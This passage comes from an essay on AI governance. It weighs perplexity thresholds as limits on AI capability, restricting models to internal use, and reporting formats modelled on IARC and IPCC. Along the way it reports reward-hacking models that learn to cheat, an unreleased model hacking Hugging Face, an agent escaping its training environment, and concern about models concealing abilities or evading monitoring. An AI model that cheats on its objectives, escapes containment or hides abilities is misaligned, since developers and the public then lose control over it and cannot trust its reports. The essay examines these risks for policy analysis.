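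A limit like this is not tied to any particular harm. The nearest thing in IARC's system is mechanistic evidence, which can count against a chemical before anyone has seen it cause a tumour. A general measure of ability might detect a danger that nobody has thought of, which a test for help with biological weapons would miss. But the threshold is also further removed from risk, because a drop in perplexity doesn't show what a model has become able to do, let alone who might be harmed.

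OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called the measure an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main one is that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. The scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026),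 a summary of Kaplan's reply, which compares perplexity with a general index of capability:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed on a perplexity limit of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by this index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, over almost three years. A limit just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted most of what OpenAI achieved in that time.

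Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the numbers by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to Mills, one reason for that concern is that models trained this way can learn to cheat if cheating earns a higher score. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies under a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

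Comparing companies is difficult too, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12 (the log-perplexity summed over its tokens). If one model splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their scores per token are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second model looks much more advanced. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to any limit. A neutral tester could solve this part of the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

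Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would notice this crude trick, but they would probably miss some subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think companies should adopt a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect that an incomplete limit would slow development somewhat and that the companies could improve it over time.

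Kaplan is right that perplexity alone would be a poor limit. But Pachocki had proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements", and had already named advances outside the first stage of training as a weakness, so they disagree less than it might seem. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research together. Evading monitoring is a much more specific hazard than predicting text well. Even so, nobody could calculate expected deaths from these measures without more information about access and safeguards.

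### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that has found a dangerous ability can also leave the model unchanged and restrict who uses it. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

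Withholding an AI model from release reduces exposure to it but doesn't change its capabilities. Similarly, keeping a chemical inside the factory would lower the public's risk without changing the chemical's IARC classification. Withholding the model does a lot to prevent misuse by outsiders, who would have to steal it or recruit an employee.

Keeping a model internal does much less to prevent harm that the model causes without anyone asking. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it.

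The risk that remains after cancelling a release depends on what the model does inside the company. Suppose employees would account for 5% of a model's tasks, but a harmful action does 20 times as much damage inside the company, where the model can reach the training systems for its successors. Of every 100 tasks, the 95 outside would contribute 95 units of expected harm and the 5 inside would contribute 5 × 20 = 100. Cancelling the release would then remove slightly less than half of the harm. The numbers are invented, but they show why counting users is a bad way to measure this kind of exposure.

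Internal use is also harder for outsiders to observe. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly, but the company makes that determination itself. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

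Even when outsiders review an AI company's work, the public may not see most of the evidence. In an early example, the non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. As with regulators' confidential files on pesticides, readers have to trust an assessor who has seen more than they have.

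### What the scientific panels publish

Two international panels now assess AI for governments, and neither has a fixed system like IARC's. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, covers what AI can do in one chapter and the risks in another. It describes the evidence for each risk and the gaps in that evidence, but it doesn't grade the evidence on a standard scale or give probabilities for most harms.

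Its 2026 edition describes the previous year's decisions carefully. It reports that several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That sentence gives the possible ability, the state of the evidence and the action taken, without claiming how likely an attack is. However, readers have to pay attention to the wording to notice this, because the format does not separate ability, evidence, action and likelihood.

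The United Nations General Assembly set up the other panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked it for an annual summary of research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. IARC's Monographs have a similar limit on recommendations, but IARC can leave risk assessment to WHO and JECFA. The UN panel has no such partner, and its mandate covers both hazard identification and risk assessment without specifying how to keep them separate.

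Anthropic, an AI developer, has gone further than either panel. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims. The claim about capability is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Other claims concern the chance that a model has harmful tendencies the company has missed, and others concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A critic can accept the claim about capability and dispute those about safeguards.

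Readers need to interpret the report's probability terms as carefully as IARC's "probably". Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe harmful tendencies across all situations without its knowledge. Each of its four supporting arguments makes such tendencies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining the arguments to reach a stronger conclusion works if they are independent. For example, if two checks each miss 20% of dangerous models, only 4% get past both when the checks' errors are unrelated (0.2 × 0.2), but 20% do when both checks miss the same models.

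### Options for reporting

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, already uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. It rates confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how well experts agree. It describes the likelihood of an outcome with terms that each have a numerical range. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.

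An AI panel could do the same and add the size of the ability. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability | Helps novices succeed at a typical laboratory task about 1.4 times as often |
| Uncertainty | 0.74 to 2.62 times |
| Strength of evidence | Limited: one randomised trial of 153 people, with few successes |
| Access | Models available to the public, but with safety filters that the trial switched off |
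| Probability of harm | No estimate based on this result |

The last row would keep readers from applying Righetti's estimate of a 1.0% annual chance of an epidemic to this trial. That estimate assumed a clear effect on a more demanding task, so applying it here would make the trial look much more alarming than it was.

Even with separate scales, readers can misread the words. In experiments published by David Budescu and colleagues in 2009, people who read the IPCC's sentences took "very likely" to mean a considerably lower probability than the IPCC intended. They did better when the number appeared next to the word. The IPCC's likelihood scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Righetti's reviewers put the annual probability of an epidemic at 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it, and this sixfold increase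 would not show on the scale. For such harms, a panel should publish the numbers and their ranges.

Panels could also pair each capability finding with a risk assessment, as IARC and JECFA did for aspartame. Ideally, different people would produce the finding and the assessment, because a developer that assesses its own model has an interest in the results of both. Anthropic's policy requires some outside review. If one of its models crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the risk report omits important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete version and publish a commentary. Below that threshold, outside review is mostly optional.

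The timing is harder to arrange for AI than for a sweetener. People had been consuming aspartame for about forty years, so a few weeks' delay made little difference. An AI panel that waits a year for a risk assessment may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. Publishing early is also dangerous, because announcing that a model can find flaws in banking software helps thieves as well as banks. Security researchers deal with this by telling a software maker about a flaw privately, often allowing 90 days for a fix before they publish. A panel could agree on a similar period with developers, but it should be short, and the panel should be able to end it early if people are already misusing the ability.

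### The case against separating them

Publishing a capability finding without an estimate of exposure can lead to the same misreadings that IARC has struggled with for decades. A headline that a model "can help make biological weapons" would alarm people even if the model is kept inside a laboratory and gives experts almost no help. IARC's cannabis announcement showed that a correct explanation doesn't prevent every such headline. On this view, a panel that knows it will be misread should publish nothing until it can also say how large the risk is.

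But the risk estimate may be mostly guesswork. Experts' forecasts for the laboratory trial were much too high, and Murray and colleagues' human and AI estimates for the same cyberattack sometimes differed more than tenfold. If a panel combined such guesses with a well-run capability test, the result would look like a measurement, and a government might give it too much weight. METR and Anthropic's researchers were highly uncertain how to interpret the evidence in the October assessment, even with inside access.

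The first objection is a reason to include a risk estimate in every announcement, and the second is a reason to leave most of them out. A panel can address much of both by publishing the capability finding with whatever is known about access and safeguards, and adding a risk estimate only when the panel can list the assumptions behind it. Where it has no estimate, the panel can work through a simple scenario, like the fraud example, and let readers put in their own figures.

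Waiting for a good estimate in every case would be worse. In May 2025, Anthropic had no reliable estimate of the chance of an attack, but it still had to decide whether to release Opus 4 with or without the classifiers.
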